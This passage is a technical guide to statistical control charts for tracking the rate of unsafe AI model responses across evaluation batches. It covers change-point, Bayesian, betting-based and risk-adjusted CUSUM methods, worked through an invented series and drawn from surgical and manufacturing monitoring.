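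## Change-point, Bayesian and betting-based alternatives

A self-starting chart scores each batch only once, on arrival. In the invented series, batch 10 is compared with a record that already contains batches 7 to 9. Change-point charts instead re-examine the whole history after every batch, Bayesian charts add knowledge from outside that history, and betting-based charts can work without an estimate of the in-control rate.

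### Change-point charts

A change-point chart considers every possible split of the record into an earlier and a later part, and tests whether the unsafe rate is higher in the later part. If the split with the strongest evidence of an increase passes a threshold, the chart raises an alarm and uses that split to estimate when the change happened.

Ross, Tasoulis and Adams built a version for yes-or-no outcomes in *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown*. They use Fisher's exact test, which relies on the same hypergeometric calculation as the binomial Q chart, so the unknown starting rate cancels out. A Q chart makes only one of these comparisons, between the latest batch and all earlier batches.

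The first 10 batches of the invented series can be split in two at nine points. The split after batch 6 compares 13 unsafe responses out of 240 with 21 out of 160. If all 400 responses had the same chance of being unsafe, 21 or more of the 34 unsafe ones would fall in the last four batches 0.62% of the time. The same calculation gives 2.4% for the split after batch 5 and 2.2% for the split after batch 7, so both are weaker evidence of a change. The Q chart compares batch 10 with the nine batches before it, and that split gives 24%.

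A p-value of 0.62% would be strong evidence for a split chosen in advance, but the chart selected this one as the most extreme of nine, and each could have looked unusual by chance. With 34 unsafe responses scattered at random over ten batches, at least one split would have a p-value of 0.62% or less about 2% of the time. This is less than nine times 0.62% because neighbouring splits share most of their data, and because counts are whole numbers, so the chance of a p-value this low at any one split is often below 0.62%. The chart also repeats the search after every batch, which adds more chances for a false alarm.

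No simple formula gives the right threshold, so Ross and colleagues simulated a million sequences of 2,000 responses and set a separate threshold for each step. Shen and colleagues do much the same for their EWMA. Ross and colleagues also smoothed the test results across neighbouring splits, which gives the statistic more possible values and brings the false-alarm rate closer to its target.

The simulated sequences all had a failure rate of 50%, so the chart gives fewer false alarms than intended at lower rates. With a target ARL of 500 and the stronger of two smoothing settings, the actual ARL was 589 at a rate of 10%, 622 at 5% and 971 at 1%. At the rates in the invented series, the ARL is therefore about a quarter above its target.

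These run lengths count single responses. An ARL of 500 responses is only 12.5 batches of 40, or about one false alarm every three months with weekly batches. The longest ARL in the published table is 5,000 responses, or 125 batches. At the 400th response, the threshold for that ARL corresponds to a p-value of 0.26% or less, so the split after batch 6 would not raise an alarm.

The delays in the next table are also in responses. Each chart had a target ARL of 500, and the rate started at 10%.

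| Rise from 10% to | Change-point chart, 50 earlier responses | Change-point chart, 300 earlier responses | CUSUM given both true rates | CUSUM given rates 10 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 163 | 56 | 44 | 497 |
| 30% | 42 | 21 | 19 | 71 |
| 40% | 18 | 13 | 12 | 30 |

With 300 earlier responses, the change-point chart is nearly as fast as a CUSUM set with the true rates. Ross and colleagues added the last column to show how badly a CUSUM does when its rates are slightly wrong, but the 497 exaggerates the effect. That CUSUM used 20% as its in-control rate, so a rise to 20% put the process exactly in control by its settings, and its delay was its in-control ARL. The figures for a rise to 30% are a fairer comparison. Ross and colleagues also tested only rates that were too high, and rates that were too low would have given faster detection and more false alarms.

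The change-point chart's main advantage over a self-starting CUSUM is that an old shift stays detectable. If every batch after the tenth also had 5 unsafe responses, the chart could still split the record after batch 6, and the p-value for that split would fall to 0.10% by batch 20. Having only six batches before the change limits how strong the evidence can become, but it doesn't weaken as these later batches are added.

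Storage and computing time grow with the length of the record, but this hardly matters for a few hundred responses. For long streams, the chart can test only recent splits and keep a running total of everything older. The published thresholds assume a test after every response, so a chart that tests only after each batch needs its own thresholds, simulated at the evaluator's batch size and likely rate.

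### Predicting the next batch from a prior

Bayesian charts describe the unknown unsafe rate p with a probability distribution. A beta distribution with parameters a and b is convenient for counts, because a and b act like the numbers of unsafe and safe responses already seen. After s unsafe responses out of N, the update adds s to a and N − s to b.

To predict the next batch, the evaluator averages the binomial probability of x unsafe responses out of n over every possible rate, weighted by how plausible each rate is now:

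P(x) = ∫ C(n, x) pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ × pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹/B(a, b) dp = C(n, x) × B(a + x, b + n − x)/B(a, b)

Here a and b are the updated values, and B is the beta function, which scales a beta distribution so that its total probability is 1. The result is the beta-binomial distribution, which is wider than a binomial distribution because it includes the uncertainty about p.

Someone with no prior knowledge commonly starts with a = b = ½. Before batch 7 of the invented series, the parameters are then 13.5 and 227.5, and the predicted chance of 5 or more unsafe responses in that batch is 8.6%. Treating the observed rate of 5.4% as exact would give 6.4%.

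### The predictive ratio CUSUM

A single prediction can only flag one unusual batch. To detect lasting shifts, Bourazas, Sobas and Tsiamyrtzis (2023), in *Predictive ratio CUSUM (PRC)*, compare two predictions for each batch. One assumes that nothing has changed. The other multiplies a by a factor k, which multiplies the expected odds of an unsafe response by k. With k = 2, the chart looks for a doubling of the odds. If L is the probability of the observed count under the shifted prediction divided by its probability under the unshifted one, the chart is

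Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln Lₜ)

For binomial counts, the combinations cancel and leave

L = [B(ka + x, b + n − x)/B(ka, b)] / [B(a + x, b + n − x)/B(a, b)]

Before batch 7, the unshifted prediction has a mean of 5.6% and the shifted one 10.6%. Batch 7's count of 5 unsafe responses is about three times as probable under the shifted prediction, so ln L is 1.12 and the sum rises from zero to 1.12. A count of 3 would have left the sum almost unchanged. Unlike a sum of Q scores, this sum converts directly to a likelihood ratio. It reaches 3.47 by batch 10, which means the counts since the last zero are 32 times as probable under the shifted predictions as under the unshifted ones.

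The chart still updates its baseline with every batch, so a shift in the rate still gradually becomes part of the baseline. The same count of 5 adds 1.12 to the chart's statistic at batch 7, 0.83 at batch 8 and 0.32 at batch 10.

Bourazas and colleagues compared the predictive ratio CUSUM with the self-starting CUSUM on 50 batches of 40 trials with a failure rate of 2.5%, conditions close to those many evaluators face. They raised the odds of failure by 50% or 100%, starting at the 11th, 26th or 41st batch. Each chart had a 5% chance of at least one false alarm over the 50 batches. The predictive ratio CUSUM detected the shift more often in every case, even without prior information, and its lead was largest for the earliest shift.

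That result favours the Bayesian chart for small counts, but the self-starting CUSUM in the comparison used Quesenberry-style normal scores, with infinite scores replaced by the 99.5th percentile. A CUSUM of mid-p scores might have done better. The alarm limits also came from 100,000 simulated sequences at the true rate of 2.5%, which an evaluator would not know. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) mentions new work on predictive Bayesian CUSUMs that guarantee in-control performance, which may remove this weakness. The R package *bayespm* implements the binomial version of the chart.

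### What a prior is worth

A prior can substitute for missing history. In the same simulations, Bourazas and colleagues also ran the chart with a prior equivalent to four batches at the true rate of 2.5% (4 failures in 160 trials). The prior improved the chart's performance, most of all when the shift came early. This may be because a prior raises the ceiling δ√c on the detectable difference more when there are few earlier batches. If the prior simply adds four batches to the record, the ceiling rises by 18% when there are 10 earlier batches, but by only 2% when there are 100.

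For evaluators, the obvious source of a prior is the previous model version's results. Bourazas and colleagues recommend a *power prior*, which counts each historical result as a fraction of a new one. The fraction runs from 0, which ignores the old data, to 1, which treats them as if they came from the current process.

Suppose the previous version's record contains 160 responses (four batches) and the evaluator gives them full weight. The next table shows the sum for the invented series, with k = 2, for two such records. One has 9 unsafe responses (5.6%), which matches the new model's rate, and the other has 20 (12.5%).

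| Batch | No prior information | Prior of 9 unsafe in 160 | Prior of 20 unsafe in 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 1.12 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 1.95 | 2.22 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 3.47 | 4.30 | 1.03 |

The correct prior helps a little, but the wrong one does much more harm because the rise to about 12.5% brings the model back to the rate expected under that prior. The chart would therefore barely react if developers had made the new version safer and the improvement then wore off, which is when an evaluator would most want an alarm.

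The opposite error causes false alarms. If the previous version had given only 1 unsafe response in 160, the sum would have reached 3.2 by batch 6, before the counts had risen.

An evaluator can check whether the prior conflicts with new data before relying on it. Fisher's test comparing the old record of 20 out of 160 with the first six batches gives a one-sided p-value of about 1%, which is reason enough to drop the old record or reduce its weight. But a prior is most useful before those six batches exist, when this check isn't possible. Bourazas and colleagues tested only priors centred on the true value, so their simulations don't measure the harm from a conflicting prior. For a new model version, it seems wise to give the old record a small weight unless there is a specific reason to expect the same rate.

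### Betting against the in-control state

All the charts so far need an estimate of the in-control rate, or a way to cancel it out. A newer approach needs only an upper bound on that rate. It starts from the *e-value*, a non-negative number calculated from the data whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Here the null hypothesis is that the model is in control.

An e-value is easiest to understand as the money a gambler has after betting on unsafe responses. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets at odds that are fair or unfavourable as long as the model is in control. The gambler can't expect to make a profit at those odds, so a large fortune is evidence that the model is not in control.

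Suppose the cap on the in-control rate is p₀ and the evaluator wants to detect a rise to q. Each unsafe response multiplies the money by q/p₀, and each safe one multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − p₀). If the true rate is p, the expected multiplier is

p × q/p₀ + (1 − p) × (1 − q)/(1 − p₀)

which equals 1 when p = p₀ and is less than 1 when p is lower. The gambler's expected wealth therefore never rises above 1 while the rate stays within the cap.

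This remains true if the gambler watches the results and decides when to stop. If the gambler's rule is to stop as soon as wealth reaches 20, expected wealth on stopping is still at most 1, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. In general, the probability of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, which is known as Ville's inequality. The bound holds even if an evaluator checks the results after every response, stops early or continues for longer than planned.

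A single bet is a poor monitor because the gambler loses steadily while the model is in control. With a cap of 5.6% and q = 11.2%, a unit staked at batch 1 of the invented series would be worth less than 0.01 after batch 6. A unit staked at batch 7 would be worth 427 after batch 10, but nobody would know in advance to start at batch 7.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by staking a new unit at every step and adding up the wealth. If L is the latest batch's combined multiplier, the total is

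Mₜ = (Mₜ₋₁ + 1) × Lₜ, starting from M₀ = 0

and the chart raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. The in-control ARL is then at least 1/α, and the proof takes one line. The total staked by step t is t, and fair bets cannot be expected to return more than that, so the expected number of steps until the alarm is at least the expected wealth at the alarm, which is at least 1/α. The proof needs no simulation and no large sample.

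In the invented series, the total wealth is 0.7 after batch 6, then 6.3, 27.6, 229 and 865 after batches 7 to 10. A threshold of 118, which guarantees an ARL close to that of the self-starting CUSUM with h = 3, signals at batch 9. A threshold of 370 signals at batch 10. The ordinary CUSUM with a known rate also signalled at batch 9, but without a guaranteed ARL.

Shin and colleagues also compared an e-detector with a CUSUM that was given the rates before and after a rise from 50% to 60%. The e-detector was given only the in-control rate, yet its delays were often shorter. It covered many possible values of q by averaging the wealth from bets on different values, and an average of e-detectors is itself an e-detector. They used the same method on eight seasons of wins and losses by the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. With the initial win rate capped at 49%, it raised an alarm in the 2014–15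 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, an analyst can make the stakes add up to 1 instead of staking a full unit each time. This is a much stronger guarantee than an ARL, but the later a change comes, the longer it takes to detect.

### What the bets still assume

The guarantee requires each response's chance of being unsafe, given everything before it, to be at most the cap. The rate can drift or jump as long as it stays within the cap. If the responses are independent, only the average chance across a batch's prompts needs to be within the cap.

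The cap is hard to choose. An evaluator who was unsure of the 5.6% and set the cap at 8% to leave a margin, with q = 16%, would have a total of only 18 after batch 10. If later batches also had 5 unsafe responses each, the total would trigger the alarm at a threshold of 118 at batch 17 instead of batch 9. The chart also can't detect a change that stays below the cap, such as a rise from 2% to 5%. A cap is most useful when the developer has already committed to a maximum acceptable rate, because an alarm then means that the model has probably exceeded that rate. A chart with such a cap needs no history, so it can start with the first batch and isn't affected by errors in a baseline.

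The response-by-response bet is invalid when failures cluster, because once a model has complied with one wording of a harmful request, its chance of complying with the other wordings is far above the cap. Shin and colleagues' bet for bounded measurements avoids this problem. The evaluator treats the whole batch's unsafe rate r as one measurement and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(r/p₀ − 1), with λ between 0 and 1. This is valid however the failures cluster within the batch, provided the batch's expected rate is within the cap. With λ = 0.5 and the 5.6% cap, the wealth in the invented series is 60 after batch 10. Two more batches with 5 unsafe responses each would take it past 118, so protecting against clustering delays the alarm by three batches here.

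The predictive ratio CUSUM also fits this framework, because its ratio L is a fair bet if the true rate is a draw from the prior. An alarm limit of ln 118, or 4.77, therefore guarantees an average run length of at least 118, but only when averaged over the rates the prior allows. This limit is cautious, and a limit set by simulation would be lower. With either of the first two priors in the table, the CUSUM does not reach 4.77 by batch 10.

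### Bets on language model outputs

Counting unsafe responses reduces each text to a yes-or-no label, so it misses changes in the outputs that don't affect the label. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) bet on the texts themselves in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*. At each step, a classifier trained on the earlier texts predicts which features distinguish recent outputs from older ones. The bet wins if the next text has more of those features than texts in a fixed calibration set from before monitoring. The classifier can change its prediction at any time, as long as it makes each prediction before seeing the next text and never trains on the calibration set.

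One version of the bettor uses a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the texts, which makes an alarm easier to investigate. In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%, and the bettor learned to use the question of whether a review mentioned the restaurant's atmosphere. It detected the shift faster than monitors with a fixed measure, including one given a written description of the shift.

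The test closest to real deployment used AI-drafted, doctor-edited clinical notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive bettors again outperformed the fixed monitors. Those using numerical representations of the text were fastest, because the update had changed the notes in many ways at once. The question-asking version was slower but gave the hospital's AI team findings it could act on, such as that doctors were removing less unnecessary material from the drafts. This version cost about $14 per stream in model fees.

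Because the calibration set replaces the exact in-control average, the ARL guarantee holds only in the limit of a large set. Zhou and colleagues found that 30 calibration texts were enough in simulations with scores spread over a wide range, but 30 would be far too few for a rare yes-or-no outcome. At an unsafe rate of 5.6%, 18% of calibration sets of 30 would contain no unsafe response. With such a set, a bettor who bet on the unsafe mark would gain from every unsafe response and never lose on a safe one. With λ = 0.5 and a threshold meant to give a false alarm every 118 batches of 40, this bettor would raise a false alarm after about five batches.

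The assumptions are harder to meet in live use. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for alarms on shifts in refusals and unsafe responses, but warns that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools feed results back into later prompts. The order of the data then matters, so methods that treat all orderings as equally likely, such as Fisher's test, are no longer justified. Xie presents no experiments. Evaluation batches with prompts fixed in advance and run in separate conversations avoid most of these problems, so they are worth keeping even where live monitoring exists.

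### Comparison with self-starting charts

| Chart | Assumption while in control | False-alarm guarantee | What the evaluator must supply | Invented series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-starting CUSUM, mid-p scores, h = 3 | Independent responses at one constant rate | ARL of about 118, approximate for small counts | Sound early batches | Alarm at batch 10 |
| Change-point chart | Independent responses at one constant rate | ARL set by simulation, too long at low rates | Simulated thresholds and sound early batches | No alarm by batch 10 at an ARL of 125 batches |
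| Predictive ratio CUSUM | Independent responses at one constant rate, consistent with the prior | ARL set by simulation, or guaranteed on average over the prior | A prior and the size of shift to detect | No alarm by batch 10 at the guaranteed limit of 4.77 |
| E-detector with a cap | Chance of an unsafe response never above the cap | ARL of at least 1/α, for any amount of data | A defensible cap | Alarm at batch 9 with a cap of 5.6%, at batch 17 with 8% |
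| Monitoring by betting on texts | Independent outputs from the same source as the calibration set | ARL of at least 1/α only as the calibration set grows | A calibration set and a way to represent texts | Not applicable to counts alone |

The e-detector is the best choice for an evaluator who can justify a cap close to the model's normal rate. Without such a cap, the mid-p CUSUM is still the simplest option for the first months. A change-point test works well alongside it because it needs no extra data and can find an old shift that the CUSUM has absorbed. The predictive ratio CUSUM is worth the extra work mainly when the evaluator has a trustworthy record from the same model and similar prompts.

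## Adjusting for batches with different prompts and conditions

In the invented series, the expected unsafe rate rises from 5.6% to 12.8% only because the mix changes from 32 direct and 8 adversarial prompts to 16 direct and 24 adversarial. In the totals, this looks the same as a model becoming more than twice as likely to fail.

The change of mix would greatly increase the false-alarm rate of a p chart that raises an alarm at 7 unsafe responses. An unchanged model reaches 7 in about 0.4% of batches with the original mix and 24% with the new one, so the average run length (ARL) falls from about 270 batches to about four.

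A change in the mix of prompts can also hide a real decline in safety. Suppose the odds of an unsafe response doubled on every prompt, where the odds are p/(1 − p) and p is the probability of an unsafe response. The rate would rise from 2% to 3.9% for direct requests and from 20% to 33.3% for adversarial ones. If the evaluator also switched to 38 direct and 2 adversarial prompts, the expected count of unsafe responses would be 2.16, slightly below the 2.24 expected with the original mix and rates.

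There are several remedies, and the ones that use more of the data also assume more about the prompts.

### Anchor prompts

The simplest adjustment is to include a fixed set of *anchor prompts* in every batch, with the same wording, settings and grader each time. The evaluator charts the anchors separately, using any of the earlier methods. Because the mix of anchors never changes, the evaluator doesn't need to know how hard each prompt is. In the invented series, every batch has at least 16 direct and 8 adversarial prompts, so those 24 could have been anchors, with an expected count of 1.92 in every batch.

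Using only the anchor prompts discards the data from the other prompts, which makes a change harder to detect. If the model's odds of an unsafe response doubled, the count from the 24 anchors would rise by 1.1 standard deviations. The count from all 40 prompts in the new mix would rise by 1.7, provided the evaluator knew how often to expect unsafe responses to them.

Anchors also become less useful over time. A developer may train on them, deliberately or not, and they can't include attacks devised after the set was written. It seems best to replace a few at a time and to run the old and new prompts together for several batches.

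Repeating the same anchor prompts can also make the failure count vary less than a binomial chart assumes. If the same two anchors fail every week and the others never do, a third failure is probably a real change in behaviour, but the chart would treat it as ordinary noise. Evaluators should therefore compare anchors prompt by prompt as well as in total.

The choice of anchors matters as much as keeping them fixed. In 2023, researchers tested GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, by asking whether each of 500 prime numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* gives the accuracy as 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* attributes much of this apparent drop to the choice of numbers. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Because the test had no composite numbers,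 this change in the usual guess looked like a loss of ability. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time* gives later figures from the same research, which cover both primes and composites and show a smaller fall, from 84% to 51%.

A set of only harmful requests has a similar weakness, because a model that began to refuse everything would appear safer. Adding a few harmless anchors would make the excessive refusals visible.

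### Separate charts for each prompt type

An evaluator who wants to use all the prompts can split each batch by type and keep one chart per type. This assumes that the labels are right and that prompts within a type are about equally hard. The evaluator doesn't need to know the rate for each type, because a binomial Q chart cancels it out and also allows for the changing number of prompts.

Each chart has little data, however. With 32 direct prompts per batch and an unsafe response rate of 2%, about half of batches contain no unsafe responses to those prompts. Several charts together also give more false alarms than one.

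If each type of batch has its own chart, a fault that affects every type a little may not trigger any of them. *Control charts in a multi product environment* (Muehlenstaedt, 2018) describes this problem at W. L. Gore & Associates, the maker of Gore-Tex fabrics. One plant made 147 products in a year, most in fewer than ten lots. A defective raw material used in several products would have spread its effects over several charts, and most products had too few lots for a usable chart.

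An evaluator can also get a single figure by averaging the rates for each prompt type with fixed weights, such as 80% direct and 20% adversarial. This doesn't work when a batch has no prompts of one of the types. *Direct risk standardisation* found similar gaps in hospital data, where each of the 146 English hospitals it examined had no patients with certain combinations of characteristics. The more finely an evaluator divides the prompts, the more often a batch will be missing a type.

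### Standardised scores on one chart

Muehlenstaedt's solution was to subtract each product's average from its measurements, divide by its standard deviation, and plot all the scores on one chart. The equivalent for a batch of prompts with different expected rates is

z = (x − Σp)/√(Σp(1 − p))

where x is the number of unsafe responses and the sums run over all the prompts in the batch. For the invented series, all ten scores are between −0.2 and 0.6, so there is no sign of a change.

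A p chart can use the same two sums to set its limits. With three-sigma limits, 7 unsafe responses would raise an alarm in the original mix and 12 in the new one. In *The Monitoring and Improvement of Surgical-Outcome Quality*, Woodall, Fogel and Steiner describe charts of this kind for surgery, with patients grouped into blocks of, for example, 30. They point out that waiting for a block to fill delays detection. Grouping causes less delay in AI evaluations, because all the results in a batch usually arrive together.

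Pooling assumes that the average for each type is well known, which isn't true when a type has few past batches. If a product has only two lots, its two scores are always 0.71 and −0.71, whatever the measurements were. Muehlenstaedt simulated a stable year at the plant on a chart with a nominal ARL of about 370. The simulated ARL was 778 with ordinary means and standard deviations. It was 117 with medians and the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that resists outliers, because that measure is often close to zero for products with few lots. A median with a different robust measure of spread came closest to the nominal ARL, at 392.

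A pooled chart also dilutes the signal from a fault that affects only a few types. In simulations that included occasional outliers, the best of these charts had an ARL of 151 when nothing was wrong. A shift of four standard deviations in the 511 lots made with a common raw material cut the ARL to 47. The same shift in the 67 lots made with one tooling part cut it only to 145, almost the same as with no shift. An evaluator with many prompt types should therefore keep the separate charts for the types that matter most.

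### The risk-adjusted CUSUM

*Risk adjustment* means judging each result against the rate expected for its prompt type and conditions. The best-known chart of this kind comes from heart surgery. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) uses the chart to tell whether a surgeon's performance has worsened or the patients have become sicker.

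They define a decline as a multiplication of the odds by a factor R. This works for any starting rate, whereas a rate of 60% can't double. If a prompt's expected rate is p, its odds are p/(1 − p). After the decline the odds are Rp/(1 − p), and converting them back gives a new rate of

p′ = Rp/(1 − p + Rp)

The score for each response is the logarithm of how much more probable the result is after the decline than before it. An unsafe response has probability p′ after and p before, and a safe one has 1 − p′ after and 1 − p before. Dividing gives

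score for an unsafe response = log(R/(1 − p + Rp))

score for a safe response = log(1/(1 − p + Rp))

With R = 2, an unsafe response to a direct request (p = 2%) scores 0.67 and a safe one scores −0.02. For an adversarial prompt (p = 20%), the scores are 0.51 and −0.18. An unsafe response therefore raises the total more when it is less expected, and a safe one lowers it more when the prompt is harder. The chart adds up the scores like any other CUSUM.

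Steiner and colleagues tested the method on 6,994 operations at one British centre between 1992 and 1998. They estimated each patient's risk from the first two years of data, which included 2,218 operations and 143 deaths within 30 days. They used logistic regression, which models the log of the odds as a constant plus an amount for each risk factor. The only factor they needed was the Parsonnet score, a standard summary of age, diabetes and other conditions before surgery. Predicted mortality ranged from 2.5% to 86%.

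Two of the resulting charts show why the adjustment matters. Only 2.5% of the trainee surgeons' patients died, and an unadjusted CUSUM signalled that the trainees were doing unusually well. One experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart signalled unusually poor results. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had operated on low-risk patients and the experienced surgeon on high-risk ones.

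Adding up observed minus expected deaths also adjusts for risk, but it detects worsening performance more slowly than the risk-adjusted CUSUM. When Steiner and colleagues set both charts to the same in-control ARL, the CUSUM took an average of 215 patients to detect a doubling of the odds of death, compared with 485 for observed minus expected. Woodall and colleagues caution that the risk-adjusted CUSUM is often described as optimal based on a proof that assumes identically distributed results, which patients with different risks do not have.

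An evaluator can use the same regression to adjust for conditions other than prompt type, such as the language, the length of the conversation or the sampling temperature (which sets how random the model's word choices are). Each condition adds its own amount to the log-odds. Leaving out interaction terms means assuming that a condition has the same effect on every prompt type, and Woodall and colleagues note that surgical models almost never include these terms. Surgical models often have 20 to 30 risk factors, far more than an evaluator could estimate from a few dozen unsafe responses.

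### The invented series with its prompt mix

Both scores share the term −log(1 − p + Rp), and an unsafe response adds log R to it. The score for a whole batch is therefore

x log R − Σ log(1 − p + Rp)

With R = 2, each unsafe response adds 0.69 to the chart. For a batch with the original mix of 32 direct and 8 adversarial prompts, the sum to subtract is 2.09, so it takes at least 4 unsafe responses to raise the chart. For the new mix of 16 direct and 24 adversarial prompts, the sum is 4.69, so it takes at least 7.

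The next table gives the chart for the invented series with its actual mix, and the chart the same counts would have produced if the mix had stayed at 32 and 8.

| Batch | Unsafe responses | Expected, actual mix | Chart, actual mix | Expected, constant mix | Chart, constant mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.00 | 2.24 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 5 | 5.12 | 0.00 | 2.24 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 5 | 5.12 | 0.00 | 2.24 | 2.75 |
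| 9 | 6 | 5.12 | 0.00 | 2.24 | 4.81 |
| 10 | 5 | 5.12 | 0.00 | 2.24 | 6.19 |

With the actual mix of prompts, the chart is at zero after every batch, so the change in mix caused the alarm on the self-starting CUSUM. With a constant mix, the same counts would have been strong evidence of a less safe model. At batch 9, the chart would have passed 4.77, the limit that guarantees an ARL of at least 118 batches. The guarantee from the betting-based charts applies here because each batch score is the log of a bet that is fair if the expected rates are right.

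The model may have changed even when the chart is at zero. The last four invented batches have 21 unsafe responses, compared with 20.5 expected. A rough 95% interval for the change in the odds of an unsafe response runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of about two thirds.

Scoring whole batches keeps the arbitrary order of the prompts from affecting the chart. Suppose the evaluator instead updated the chart after each response, and the 5 unsafe responses in batch 7 were all to adversarial prompts. The chart would finish the batch at 2.55 if those responses came last and at zero if they came first.

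The batch score also depends only on the number of unsafe responses, not on which prompts produced them. If all 5 in batch 7 had come from the 16 direct requests, where only 0.32 were expected, the chart would still be at zero, even though the chance of 5 or more from those requests is about 1 in 90,000 at the expected rate. The chart assumes that a decline multiplies the odds equally on all prompts, so an evaluator also needs a separate chart for direct requests to catch a failure like this.

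### Limits that follow the mix

Risk adjustment corrects the scores, but a fixed limit still gives different false-alarm rates for different mixes. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, set a limit that gave an in-control ARL of 7,500 patients for the heart surgery data, then calculated the chart's ARL for more than 100,000 other patient mixes. The ARL ranged from about 6,100 to 10,800 for mixes like those of six individual surgeons. It was 4,300 for an artificial mix of extremely high-risk patients and 12,400 for one of extremely low-risk patients. The average risk affected the ARL much more than the shape of the risk distribution did.

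Wittenberg also simulated single runs in which the mix changed after 200 patients. In one, sicker patients arrived and the chart signalled at patient 349, although performance had not changed. In another, the odds of death doubled as healthier patients arrived, and the chart never signalled. Single runs like these don't establish how often such errors occur.

Charts detect a change sooner when the cases are high-risk. When Wittenberg reset the limits to give every mix an ARL of 7,500, a doubling of the odds took an average of 142 patients to detect in the high-risk mix and 296 in the low-risk one. Prompts that the model sometimes fails are likewise more informative than prompts it almost never fails. If the odds doubled, the chart for the invented series would rise by an average of 0.63 per batch with the original mix and 1.29 with the new one.

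Recomputing the control limit for each case corrects for varying false-alarm rates. In *Dynamic Probability Control Limits for Risk-Adjusted Bernoulli Cumulative Sum Charts*, Zhang (2015) simulates many in-control charts, as Shen and colleagues did for changing sample sizes, but gives each simulated patient the actual patient's risk. In the simulations, the in-control ARL stayed near its target without any assumption about which patients would come next.

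For evaluation batches, the computer would draw an outcome for each prompt at its expected rate and add up the outcomes. If the chance of a false alarm in the first batch is limited to 0.5%, a batch with the original mix would need 7 unsafe responses to raise an alarm (a score of 2.76), and one with the new mix would need 12 (a score of 3.63).

Control limits set by simulation can fail when unsafe responses are very rare. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, simulated limits for German hospitals based on each hospital's patient volume and risk. For a small hospital with seven low-risk patients a year, the limit was zero, and the chart signalled at every observation. More than 95% of simulated charts in such a setting never leave zero, so a limit that only 5% of them exceed is also zero. The same can happen with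 a small set of easy prompts, so evaluators should check that the limit is above zero before they chart one.

### Estimating the expected rates from little data

The charts so far assume that the expected rates are known, but an evaluator would have to estimate them. Jones and Steiner (2012), in *Assessing the effect of estimation error on risk-adjusted CUSUM chart performance*, simulated 1,000 baselines of 760 patients, with about 50 deaths in each. They designed each chart for an in-control ARL of 1,000 patients, but the true ARLs ranged from 564 to 1,420. Most of the error came from uncertainty in the overall death rate, not from the risk adjustment. At an unsafe rate of 5.6%, an evaluator would need about 22 batches of 40 prompts to collect 50 unsafe responses.

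Jones and Steiner suggest that people with little baseline data keep updating the estimates after monitoring begins, using only in-control results. Aminnayeri and Sogandi (2016), in *A Risk-Adjusted Self-Starting Bernoulli CUSUM Control Chart with Dynamic Probability Control Limits*, turned this idea into a self-starting chart. It works as follows:

1. Fit a logistic regression to the results so far, to get an expected rate for each new case.
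2. Simulate imaginary charts at those rates and set the limit from them, as Zhang does.
3. Score the new case and compare the sum with the limit.
4. If there is no alarm, add the case to the record, and refit the regression after every 25 new cases.

They report in-control ARLs between 184 and 194 with only 10 starting observations and a target ARL of 200. They also warn that a change can be severely masked if it comes after very little history, which is the same absorbed-shift problem described earlier.

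Their detection results are hard to believe. They report that an increase of 0.001 in the log-odds cut the ARL to about 51. Such an increase would raise a rate of 5% to only 5.005%, and no chart could detect that from a few dozen cases. The in-control figures may also be unreliable, because at a death rate of 6.5%, about half of all ten-patient histories contain no deaths, and ordinary logistic regression then has no finite estimate. The idea is sound, but an evaluator should run new simulations of the method's performance before relying on it.

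The invented series shows how weak the early estimates are. Its first six batches contain 192 direct prompts, which should produce about 4 unsafe responses, and 48 adversarial prompts, which should produce about 10. When the mix changes at batch 7, the expected count depends mostly on the adversarial rate, which has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. The estimate is therefore least reliable when the adjustment matters most. The expected count of 5.12 has a standard error of 0.68 batch standard deviations, compared with about 0.4 if the mix had not changed.

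Suppose 4 of the 13 unsafe responses in those six batches were to direct requests and 9 were to adversarial prompts. The estimated rates would be 2.1% and 18.8%, and a chart that used them for batches 7 to 10 would stay at zero. If the split were 7 and 6, the estimates would be 3.6% and 12.5%, and the chart would reach 0.96 by batch 10. Both splits lead to the same conclusion here, but with more prompt types and fewer failures in each, the conclusion would often change.

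### Partial pooling

An evaluator with many prompt types can estimate a separate rate for each, which is noisy, or a single rate for all, which brings back the confounding. *Partial pooling* is a compromise that pulls each type's estimate toward the average of similar types, most strongly for types with the least data. Woodall and colleagues note that hospital comparisons commonly use a model of this kind, random-intercept multilevel logistic regression. It treats each hospital's log-odds as a draw from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data.

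A simpler version for counts uses a beta prior, as in the Bayesian charts. If similar types have an average rate of m and the evaluator gives that average the weight of K responses, then a type with s unsafe responses out of n has an estimated rate of

(s + Km)/(n + K)

Suppose adversarial prompt types average 20% unsafe responses and K is 20. A new attack type with no unsafe responses in its first 10 prompts would get an estimated rate of 13%. This is more plausible than zero, and the first failure would not look like a drastic change.

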